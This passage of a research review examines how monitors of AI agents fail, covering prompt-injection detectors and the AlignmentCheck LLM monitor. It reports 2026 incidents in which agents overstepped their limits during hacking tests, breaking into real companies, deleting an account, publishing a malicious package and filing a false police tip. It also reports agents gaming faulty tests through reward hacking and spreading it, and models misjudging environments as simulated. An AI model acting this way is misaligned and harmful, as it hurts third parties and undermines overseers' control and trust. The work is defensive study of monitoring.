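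### What happens when the tools are unfamiliar

Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test data that use a tool also found in the harmless training data. To lower coverage without changing anything else, they replaced the names of randomly chosen tools in the AgentDrift test traces with an "unknown" marker.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, no tools familiar | False alarm rate, all familiar | False alarm rate, none familiar |
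|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |
| Sequence, with tool names hidden at random in training | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

Of the three ordinary detectors in the table, the sequence detector was the best with familiar tools and the worst with unfamiliar ones. The ranking changed when about half the tool calls used familiar tools. At 48% coverage, the combined detector scored 0.825, slightly below the 0.830 of the behaviour detector, which ignores tool names. An engineer who chose a detector by its score on familiar tools would have picked the one whose score would fall most with new tools.

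The cause is an input that never appeared in training. The sequence detector represents each tool by a list of 32 numbers learned in training, and it uses a single list for all unknown tools. No training trace contained an unknown tool, so the numbers in that list were never fitted to data. When the researchers held out a whole field, such as medicine, and all its tools, this untrained input raised the detector's log-odds of an attack on harmless traces by 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by nearly 700.

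The combined detector goes wrong in a similar way. In a trace with only new tools, the count for every known tool is zero. The detector treats the use of many known tools as slight evidence against an attack, so it treats the absence of each one as slight evidence for an attack, and the effect is large when all of them are absent. In the held-out fields, this multiplied the detector's estimated odds of an attack by between five and seven compared with average tool use. This raised every trace's score by the same amount, which explains the false alarms but not the poorer ranking. The ranking was poorer because the detector had learned its behaviour weights together with its tool weights, and the behaviour weights worked less well alone.

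DeepLog is meant to flag unfamiliar log messages, but the sequence detector was not designed to flag new tools. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the sequence detector several times from different random starting points, the threshold failed in every held-out field, but the direction of the failure varied between versions. Whether operators get many more false alarms or more missed attacks can therefore depend on chance during training.

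As a simple fix, the researchers replaced each tool name with the "unknown" marker 20% of the time during training, which forced the network to learn to work without it. This kept the false alarm rate nearly constant and did not worsen results on familiar tools. The AUROC still fell when every tool was unfamiliar, because the names had carried information that hiding them in training can't restore.

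This repair can't prevent every threshold failure. The embedding detector has no untrained "unknown" input, since a new tool's name is just more text to encode. A separate version was trained for each held-out field, with its threshold set by the same rule. The detector still ranked traces well in these fields, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.96. But it was too sensitive in medicine, coding and web browsing, where its false alarm rate rose to between 5% and 11%, from 0.1% on familiar fields. It wasn't sensitive enough in banking, where it caught only 35% of attacks, or in email, where it caught 62%.

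Resetting the threshold without labels helped only partly. The researchers took 200 unlabelled traces from the new field and chose the threshold that gave the usual share of alarms. This lowered the combined detector's average false alarm rate to between 22% and 31%. But at a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

New tasks had little effect on detector performance as long as the tools stayed the same. Abbasi and colleagues found no measurable change in performance on 35 AgentDrift tasks not seen in training. *DriftNet* (Pinjari, 2026) reports that the original DriftNet also did well on unseen tasks, with an F-score of 0.983. By contrast, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) reports that random splits can inflate the AUROC by up to 26 percentage points compared with splits that keep tasks separate. The difference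 probably depends on whether a new task also brings new tools. In AgentDrift, all the tasks in one field use the same set of tools, so a detector that has learned the tools has already seen most of what a new task contains.

The rankings may not reverse outside AgentDrift. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one AgentDojo environment at a time, the combined detector did not consistently rank below the behaviour detector. AgentDrift's held-out fields are an extreme case because no two fields share a tool.

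### From one benchmark to the other

The researchers then tested their AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo, where only about 7.5% of tool calls used a tool that appeared in the detectors' training data.

| Detector | AUROC, trained and tested on AgentDrift | AUROC, trained and tested on AgentDojo | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.741 | 0.482 |
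| Combined | 0.879 | 0.797 | 0.473 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.840 | 0.513 |
| Embedding | 0.998 | 0.956 | 0.481 |
| Word | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.520 |

No detector did measurably better than guessing on the new benchmark, AgentDojo. The combined detector flagged 22.5% of the successful attacks and 22.4% of the harmless runs, so its alarms didn't help tell them apart. The word detector flagged nothing. Detectors of the same design did much better when they trained on other AgentDojo tasks (middle column), so the benchmark's difficulty alone doesn't explain these results.

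The word detector is nearly perfect on each benchmark because each contains words that distinguish attacks from harmless runs. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless traces but under 5% of attacks, because different prompts produced the two kinds of trace. Removing digits barely changed the score, because many other words also distinguish them. In AgentDojo, the attacks reuse five fixed phrases, at least one of which appears in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no harmless run. A search for these phrases would have an AUROC of 0.998, but it would mostly detect that somebody had attempted an attack, since the phrases also appear in 95% of failed attacks.

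Attacked traces in AgentDrift also tend to have short tool results, and the behaviour detector relies heavily on this. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted result in each attack, the share of attacks caught fell from 77% to 3% for the combined detector and from 68% to zero for the sequence detector. A harmless update that made a tool return longer results might therefore hide attacks too. In AgentDojo, tool results are slightly longer in attacked runs than in harmless ones, the opposite of what a detector would learn from AgentDrift.

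The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks, agents and definitions of a successful attack, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. In the AgentDojo data, one model, GPT-4o, also supplied 81% of the successful attacks. Reweighting the attacks to match the mix of models in the harmless runs did not fix the combined detector. In 101 attacks, the aim was only to stop the agent from finishing its task, so an agent that failed for some other reason would also count as hijacked.

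### An LLM monitor that checks actions against the request

AlignmentCheck, an LLM monitor from Meta, did much better. It compares an agent's actions with the user's stated objective, according to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation. Its prompt includes a few worked examples, but it needs no training on traces. It is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards that Meta uses in production. However, *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as "still experimental".

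Abbasi and colleagues gave Meta's prompt to two language models, the open Llama 3.3 70B and the commercial Claude Sonnet 5.5. At each step, the monitor received the user's request and the agent's tool calls so far, and judged whether the latest call served a goal the user had not set. It did not receive the tools' results, which contained the planted instructions. One suspicious step was enough to flag the whole trace.

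| Monitor and test data | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Sonnet, AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88% | 4% | 32% |
| Llama, AgentDrift | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| Sonnet, AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |

On AgentDojo, both versions ranked traces far better than any detector trained on AgentDrift. But with Llama, more than nine in ten alarms would be false at a 2% attack rate. Sonnet's precision of 32% is more usable, although the margin of error is 20% to 59%. Sonnet's precision on AgentDrift was only 5.4%, so a security team couldn't assume the AgentDojo result would hold for its own agents.

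The monitor flags a whole trace if any one step looks suspicious, so longer traces may produce more false alarms, as longer prompts did for the maximum probe on Gemini. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of harmless steps, and the errors were independent, it would flag 18% of harmless ten-step traces and 64% of harmless fifty-step traces.

### Why the user's request is a better reference than past traces

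A trained detector compares a new session with old ones, which become out of date when the tools or tasks change. AlignmentCheck instead compares the agent's actions with the user's request in the same session, which changes with the task. In the loan example, the customer asked about a loan and its fees, and adding an outside "security audit" address as a beneficiary serves neither purpose. A language model can work that out even for a bank whose tools appear in no training trace, provided it understands what the tools do. The request is also outside the attacker's control, much like the maintenance record an operator uses to explain a jump in network traffic.

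The monitor depends on the tools' names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name on AgentDrift, the AUROC of the Llama version fell from 0.856 to 0.765. A company whose internal tools have names like "svc_417" might see a similar drop.

Comparing actions with the request also helped separate successful attacks from failed ones. In another 4,987 AgentDojo runs, the agent encountered a planted instruction but the attack failed. The Llama version flagged 21% of these runs, the Sonnet version 6%, and the word detector trained on AgentDojo 31%.

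This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. AlignmentCheck also uses far larger language models than the trained detectors do, and the researchers did not test these larger models without the user's request. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it there, which could inflate the results. Llama may also have an advantage on AgentDrift, since a model from the same family generated the traces.

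Agents sometimes depart from a user's request without any attacker, so even a perfect comparison of actions with requests would not detect attacks perfectly. *AgentTracer* (2026) compared agents' actions with their users' intentions in 100 logs that contained no attack, and flagged 38 of 394 steps. Manual review found that 25 of these were real departures from what the user wanted and 13 were flagged by mistake, which is 3.5% of the legitimate steps. The tool attributes a suspicious action to an injection only when it can trace a path to the action from an outside source, which should remove some of these alarms.

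Vague requests are a harder problem. If a user tells an agent to "deal with my inbox", the user may want it to pay an invoice that arrives by email, and the request gives the monitor little evidence of whether the payment is legitimate. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite research that found most third-party instructions to be harmless and helpful. A company could therefore weaken this kind of monitor by giving its agents broader instructions, even if their tools stay the same.

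### Detecting an agent's mistakes in a new field

Training on traces sometimes works in a new field. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to find an agent's own mistakes, such as wrong tool parameters, endless loops and carrying on after the task is finished. They made the faulty traces by inserting an error into a correct trace and having a language model continue from there.

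The detector was trained on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web browsing, then tested in a new field, embodied AI, where an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment.

| Detector, tested on embodied AI | F-score | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without training on traces | 70.9% | 11.5% |
| Trained on the other four fields | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| Also trained on embodied AI | 83.8% | 52.5% |

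In the new field, the trained detector recognised faulty traces almost as well as a detector trained on that field, but it was much worse at finding the faulty step. The system is meant to return the agent to the point just before the error, so identifying the wrong step would send the agent back to the wrong place.

TrajAD may have done better because it starts from a language model, which already contains some information about tasks outside TrajAD's training traces. Using the same method to create the errors in every field may also have helped, because any telltale signs of Liu and colleagues' method could appear in new fields too. A detector trained on AgentDrift lost this second advantage on AgentDojo, where other people had created the attacks.

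Half the TrajAD test traces were faulty. If only 2% were, and a detector caught 83% of the faulty traces and wrongly flagged 17% of the good ones, only about 9% of the traces it flagged would be faulty.

### Monitors that learn an agent's normal behaviour

Some monitors for agents do have a baseline. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) aims to block tool calls that don't fit known legitimate executions, and *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns rules about which tools an agent may use, with which inputs and in what order. A legitimate new tool has no past executions, so such a baseline has no record of its use. Operators can update AgentGuardian's rules periodically, which makes its baseline adaptive. If an attack slips into the data used for an update, the new rules could allow it.

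Few tests use new tools. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues checked, one replaced 20% of an agent's tools, but only in harmless traffic. That evaluation, like the power-grid test of DeepLog, can show whether false alarms rise but not whether the monitor misses more attacks.

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes a monitor that closely resembles the older detectors. It takes an agent system's first 20 interactions as a fixed baseline and combines 12 measures of stability, such as which tools the agents use and how often they agree, into an index between 0 and 1. The monitor calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Rath evaluated the idea only in 847 simulated workflows in which behaviour deteriorated gradually.

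A sudden, harmless change could set this monitor off. The three measures of tool use make up a quarter of the index, which started at about 0.94 in the simulations. If a company replaced all its tools and those measures fell to zero, the index would drop to about 0.70 even if nothing else changed. The baseline never changes, so the alarm would continue until somebody reset it.

Nautilus Compass (Wang, 2026), a monitor for coding agents, has had a little more testing. It compares each message the agent receives with two sets of example sentences, one for good working habits and one for mistakes such as assuming that a program works without checking. The score is the message's similarity to the closest good examples minus its similarity to the closest bad ones. The monitor therefore looks for signs of drift in the messages and doesn't examine what the agent does. Users can mark its alarms as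 true or false, and the monitor can then reweight its examples and add new ones if this improves its AUROC on a test set.

The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on 100 synthetic messages, but only after Wang added ten bad examples based on messages it had misjudged in the same test. Before that, its AUROC was 0.84. The paper's abstract gives an AUROC of 0.83 on messages from real coding sessions, but the section on that test lists the results as still to come. Wang has not yet followed real users over a longer period.

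While using the monitor, Wang did find one problem with unfamiliar input. The coding software inserts automatic messages, such as reminders and notices that a task has finished, into the same channel as the user's messages. Words like "timeout" in these automatic messages resembled some of the bad examples, and Wang estimates that the messages caused about 80% of the false alarms. A filter now skips messages that carry certain markers, but the false alarms could return if an update to the coding software changes those markers.

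## AI agents that reached live systems during tests in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into real computers during security tests. Agents in these tests are told to attack something, so an attack alone isn't a sign of trouble, and a monitor has to check whether the target is part of the test.

The fullest account concerns Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the data and told the models that they had no internet access. The models did have access, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes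 to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after its target became unreachable | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, took user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
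| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its target shut down | It recognised the company as real and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository, and got into a security company's database | The session timed out |

### How Anthropic found the break-ins

The models ran without the monitoring Anthropic applies to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had time to intervene.

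On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found three incidents by 24 July, the earliest from April. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

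Six of the 141,006 runs searched, or about one in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents. Attacks were about half as common as that in Axelsson's example of a computer installation. A monitor that caught all six runs but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would have raised about 1,410 false alarms.

Even this search missed some runs with internet access. The fourth incident, involving Opus 4.6, happened in January, but staff discovered it only in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

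Before restarting the tests, Anthropic added a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked its testing partners to check that each environment is sealed and each exercise can be solved. Prompts should now use the wording "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which is false if someone has left a connection open.

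### The false tip and other cases

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

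The false tip went unnoticed for two months, according to *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026). By then Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal use of agents, which may be how the tip was discovered.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes agents that used a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around restrictions on data access. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), and said it was changing its training.

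In another set of tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported the incident on 4 August and no longer allows internet access as standard.

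In September OpenAI, which had already disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in AI models, according to Fortune.

### Did only the meaning of the actions change?

In these incidents, the agents may have behaved as they would in any hacking exercise, and only their surroundings made the behaviour harmful. If so, this is "real" concept drift, because the same observations need a different label. A monitor that checks only whether behaviour is unusual for the task would then not flag it.

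The false tip fits this reading well, since filling in forms is a natural part of carrying out example tasks on webpages. The same submission would have been harmless on a mock website, and a monitor with access only to the agent's clicks and typing might not have been able to distinguish the mock site from the live one.

In an experiment with Mythos 5, Anthropic took the transcript of the PyPI incident, edited the evidence to make the surroundings look more real or more fake, and let the model continue from there. When the model resumed just before committing to its plan, it pursued actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time in every version. When it resumed from an earlier point, it did so 74% to 89% of the time, again with no clear effect from the edits. A monitor could have inferred almost nothing from these actions about whether the model was facing a real system.

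At the later point, signs of a real system made the model more likely to write in its reasoning that the target might be real, with the share of continuations rising from about 11% to 88%. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore have detected something that the actions did not reveal. Unambiguous evidence also changed the model's behaviour. When it read in the output that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

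The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 generally recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding an old business registration record barely changed how often it continued to engage with the company's system (67% of the time with the record, 69% without). A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the system and changed nothing. Its behaviour depended mainly on whether it had permission, which a check for real systems would not reveal.

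### What the monitors would have flagged

Anthropic also ran several existing monitors on the transcripts of three incidents, but not the one involving Opus 4.6. Its cyber classifiers normally stop users from getting help with hacking. Auto mode, a safeguard in the coding tool Claude Code, checks each action before it happens. The offline monitor is an LLM that reads transcripts afterwards, mainly to look for sabotage.

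| Incident | Cyber classifiers: turns flagged | Auto mode: actions blocked | Offline monitor: actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | over 40% | 66% | about 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | over 40% | 55% | about 50% during the attack |
| Internal research model | over 40% | 7% | flagged after the model wrote about the harm |

The cyber classifiers would have stopped all three runs, since one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But they would also have stopped a properly sealed exercise, because the instructions alone triggered them and they flagged many actions that the models took before reaching the internet. Staff therefore couldn't have used the flags to tell which exercise had reached a real company. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers in these tests because they flag too much.

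The results for the research model come closest to what the reading predicts. Auto mode would have allowed 93% of the model's actions. Anthropic suggests that the run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and that its instructions had told auto mode not to block an exercise's intended activities. The offline monitor caught the incident only because the model identified the harm in its written output. It did not flag the tool calls or their results, perhaps because these did not clearly show that any harm had occurred.

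The Mythos 5 incident fits this reading less well. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, which led the offline monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. The remaining record therefore contained grounds for suspicion, which the monitor had missed because it relied on the model's false description of its surroundings.

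Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocks actions in sealed exercises, so its block rates of 66% and 55% are difficult to interpret. If it would block 60% there as well, its blocking an action would be little evidence that the target is real. Anthropic says its new real-time classifier reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but gives no miss rate or false alarm rate. It built the classifier after finding the first three incidents, so those three are not an independent test.

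### Signs that something had changed

Some of the behaviour was unusual even for a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to get its package published, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency. Anthropic considers this an unlikely part of a capture-the-flag task, and thinks a human participant would probably have realised that it was no longer just an evaluation. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. A monitor with a good baseline of ordinary exercises might have flagged both runs without any information about the internet connection.

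The transcripts also contained evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed individual tool results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The 79% may overstate how easy the evidence was to recognise, because good exercises imitate real systems and Anthropic doesn't report how the copies judged results from a sealed exercise. Still, the evidence was strong enough for Anthropic to revise its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, but in September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

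That conclusion weakens the idea that only the meaning changed. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes contained reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model justified by saying the environment was simulated. The environments were simulated, so the acts harmed nobody. Anthropic still treats the behaviour as a concern, because a model may not be able to tell when its surroundings are real. Harmless acts in a simulation can therefore be an early warning of what the model might do elsewhere.

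Most of the cases in the October report also involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A monitor can look for this behaviour whether the website is real or simulated.

The internet connection was open from the start in all four break-ins, so the surroundings did not suddenly change there either. The models changed where they directed their actions. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model directed roughly 1,800 of its 2,070 or so actions at the intended target before it found the real company. A monitor of network traffic could have detected the new destination even if the actions looked the same. PyPI's security systems had no information about the exercise but removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, since a malicious package on a public repository is dangerous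 whatever its author believes about the surroundings.

All 43 runs in the UK tests had an internet connection by design, so checking for one would not have been enough. A monitor would have needed information on which outside systems the model was allowed to access during the exercise.

None of the monitors that Anthropic tested learns a baseline of normal behaviour and measures departures from it. The cyber classifiers look for hacking, while auto mode and the offline monitor apply instructions about what is dangerous or permitted. The results therefore don't establish whether an anomaly detector would have flagged these incidents. To test that, researchers would need to train one on ordinary capture-the-flag runs and compare its scores for sealed exercises and for these incidents.

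## Do monitors of AI systems fail in the same way?

Monitors of AI systems fail in most of the same ways as older detectors, but nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories. In the table, "field" means a failure affected a monitor in daily use, "records" means researchers later ran a detector on data from a real system or incident, and "lab" means they used a testbed, a simulation or a benchmark.

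| Failure | Fraud | Industrial | Network | Activation probes | Agent monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of false alarms | Field | Records | Records | Lab | Lab; field for one user |
| Silence | Field | Lab | Records | Lab | Lab |
| Inputs outside what training covered | Records | Records | Records | Lab | Lab |
| Attack absorbed by an adaptive baseline | Not measured | Lab | Lab | Lab, for the threshold only | Attempts failed in the lab |
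| Same behaviour, new meaning | Field, one interview | Lab | Not tested | Not tested | Records, in part |

The field evidence on fraud comes from interviews and audits and includes few numbers. The "one user" is Wang, who traced most of a coding-agent monitor's false alarms to automatic messages. The last entry for agents is partial because the transcripts of Anthropic's break-ins also contained behaviour that was odd even for a hacking exercise. A lab result shows that a failure can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

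### A text filter that failed in both directions

The table leaves out ordinary text filters, but the best field evidence on monitors of AI systems comes from one of them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026, a small language model that labels each request or reply as harmful or harmless. The researchers tested it on live traffic of kinds it had not learned to handle.

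On conversations about gambling, the guardrail caught only 43% of the harmful cases and flagged 18% of the harmless ones. On role-play prompts, which wrap a request in a fictional scene, it caught 97% of the harmful cases but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. If 2% of role-play conversations were harmful, fewer than 3% of the conversations it flagged would be harmful, hardly better than the 2% expected from picking at random. The same frozen model missed too many harmful cases on one kind of new input and flagged far too many harmless ones on another. The averaging and maximum probes made the same two kinds of error on long prompts.

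The researchers picked cases that had caused trouble, so these figures don't describe the guardrail's usual performance. Some of the new traffic also came from people trying to get past the filter, so the change was not entirely harmless.

Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail that retrains itself when its inputs look unusual. Two new kinds of misinformation never triggered retraining because the text looked ordinary. On misinformation about territorial sovereignty, AdaptiveGuard's F-score was 0.19, while Sangfor's guardrail reached 0.99 after people identified the problem and the company retrained it. A detector of unusual inputs can therefore miss a new harm that looks ordinary, just as a bank can miss a thief who makes ordinary purchases such as groceries.

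### Most AI monitors do not learn from live data

An attack can become part of a detector's baseline only if the detector learns from the data it monitors, and most of the AI monitors that researchers have tested don't. Engineers train a probe once and freeze it, and an LLM monitor like AlignmentCheck follows a written prompt, so a month of strange requests from an attacker changes neither. The exception among the probes is one whose threshold follows live traffic. The threshold rose when harmful prompts became more common, and the probe then let most of them through.

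This protection could disappear as monitors become adaptive. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes comparing an agent's recent behaviour with an adaptive baseline as a promising approach. *GRAD* (2026) proposes a detector that keeps learning as agents take on new tasks, but the paper assumes that the labelled data for each update can be trusted, which rules out absorption without testing for it. *CAPTURE* (2026) discusses a related ambiguity in personal agents, whose stored memories may change because the user's preferences have changed or because an attacker has planted something.

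Wang's monitor shows how feedback could weaken a detector. Each time a user marks an alarm as false, the monitor multiplies the weight of the example behind it by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.05. Each time a user confirms an alarm, the monitor multiplies the weight by 1.1. An example with a weight of 1 therefore falls to the minimum after nine alarms marked as false, and needs 32 confirmed alarms to return to 1. A user who dismisses alarms out of habit during a flood of them could quickly disable an example that would take much longer to restore. The monitor checks each update against a test set, which should stop some of this if the set includes the kind of message affected.

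The one direct attack on a learning defence for agents made the defence too strict, the opposite of absorption. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied a defence that examines harmful sessions and writes rules to prevent similar ones. They hid an instruction in a message so that an agent would add an outsider to a private channel. The defence correctly flagged the harm, but wrote a rule so broad that the agent also refused legitimate invitations. The agent completed all 50 legitimate membership tasks without the poisoning and 18 of 50 with it. It still resisted the original attack in all 60 trials.

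Noor and Jiang also tried five ways of making the defence miss attacks, such as flooding its memory so that it wouldn't find a useful rule. All five failed, possibly because the defence learns a list of prohibitions, which mostly grows stricter, whereas a baseline of normal behaviour grows more permissive with each example it accepts. The result comes from a single defence, and if this explanation is right, it is weak evidence about agent monitors that learn what is normal. The defence also wrote overly strict rules after misjudging harmless sessions, with no attacker involved.

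### Attacks that arrive with a new task

Few tests combine an attack with an abrupt change in normal behaviour. Abbasi and colleagues checked eleven evaluations of agent detectors. Eight tested some limited kind of drift, three tested none, and only one of the eleven included attackers who adapt to the detector. Abbasi and colleagues' own tests included attacks in fields new to the detectors, but the detectors were not updated.

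Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, come closest to testing an adaptive baseline in this situation. Their monitor, AcMAS, reads the activations of language-model agents that work in a group. Unlike a probe, it has a baseline of the older kind, the average activations **μ** of agents known to be behaving normally. It scores each agent by

score = 1 − **h** · **μ**

where **h** is the agent's activations at the end of its reply, scaled to length 1 (as are the activations that go into the average). A score above 0.12 raises an alarm.

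The researchers built the baseline from 100 harmless records of agents answering common-sense questions. They then tested AcMAS on two other tasks, where some test cases were attacks, and added harmless records from the new task to the baseline step by step.

| Harmless records added from the new task | False alarm rate, using tools | False alarm rate, answering questions with stored memories |
|---|---|---|
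| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 150 | 70% | 8% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

At first, AcMAS flagged every harmless case on both tasks. Its F-score was 0.49, the same as a monitor would get by flagging everything when about a third of the cases are attacks.

The first hundred new records made no difference to the false alarms on tool use because they didn't lower the scores enough. Suppose harmless activations are identical within each task, and a harmless case from the new task scores 0.33 against the old baseline. If a share *p* of the baseline comes from the new task, the score falls to 0.33(1 − *p*). With 100 old and 100 new records, the score is 0.165, still above the threshold. With 200 new records, it is 0.11, just below. The alarms therefore continue for a long time and then stop within a few dozen records. The threshold doesn't widen as it did in the sliding-window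 example, so there is no long silence afterwards.

In the experiment, the researchers gave AcMAS records that they already knew to be harmless, but in actual use it might never start to recover. When agents work in rounds, AcMAS updates its baseline only from agents it hasn't flagged, so if it flags all of them, it has no data for an update. The strict rule in the failed-login example had the same flaw because it excluded every suspicious day.

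The experiment doesn't test absorption, because the attacks were in the test data and never in the updates. The researchers also didn't vary when an attack began relative to the change of task, or study attackers who gradually shift the baseline, which they left to future work.

### When the other agents are the baseline

A monitor that uses other agents' behaviour as its baseline has a further weakness, because agents can copy each other's misbehaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning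 a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in each case.

Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

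Vaid did not test a monitor with a baseline of this kind, so the danger to one is an inference. Suppose a monitor scores an action by how rare it is among the other agents:

score = −log₂ *q*

where *q* is the share of agents that do the same thing. Cheating scores 3.8 when 7% of agents cheat, 1.7 when 30% do and 0.1 when 94% do. At that point honest work scores 4.1, so the monitor would flag the agents that follow the rules. No attacker has to prepare this shift, and it could take only a few rounds.

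Two results make the inference more plausible. AcMAS worked well until about half the agents were compromised, after which its baseline became less reliable. Each round, 70% of the new baseline comes from the old one and 30% from the average of the unflagged agents, so after ten rounds the original harmless records make up less than 3% of it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that finds misbehaviour by comparing groups of agents, and notes that the tool's signal weakens when the misbehaviour is equally common in every group.

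A monitor that compares actions with a fixed rule should be much less prone to this failure. In one of Vaid's experiments, a language model reviewed each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But detecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too.

The effect also varied between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem, none of the agents in the large networks cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the 94% is not an estimate for agents working in companies.

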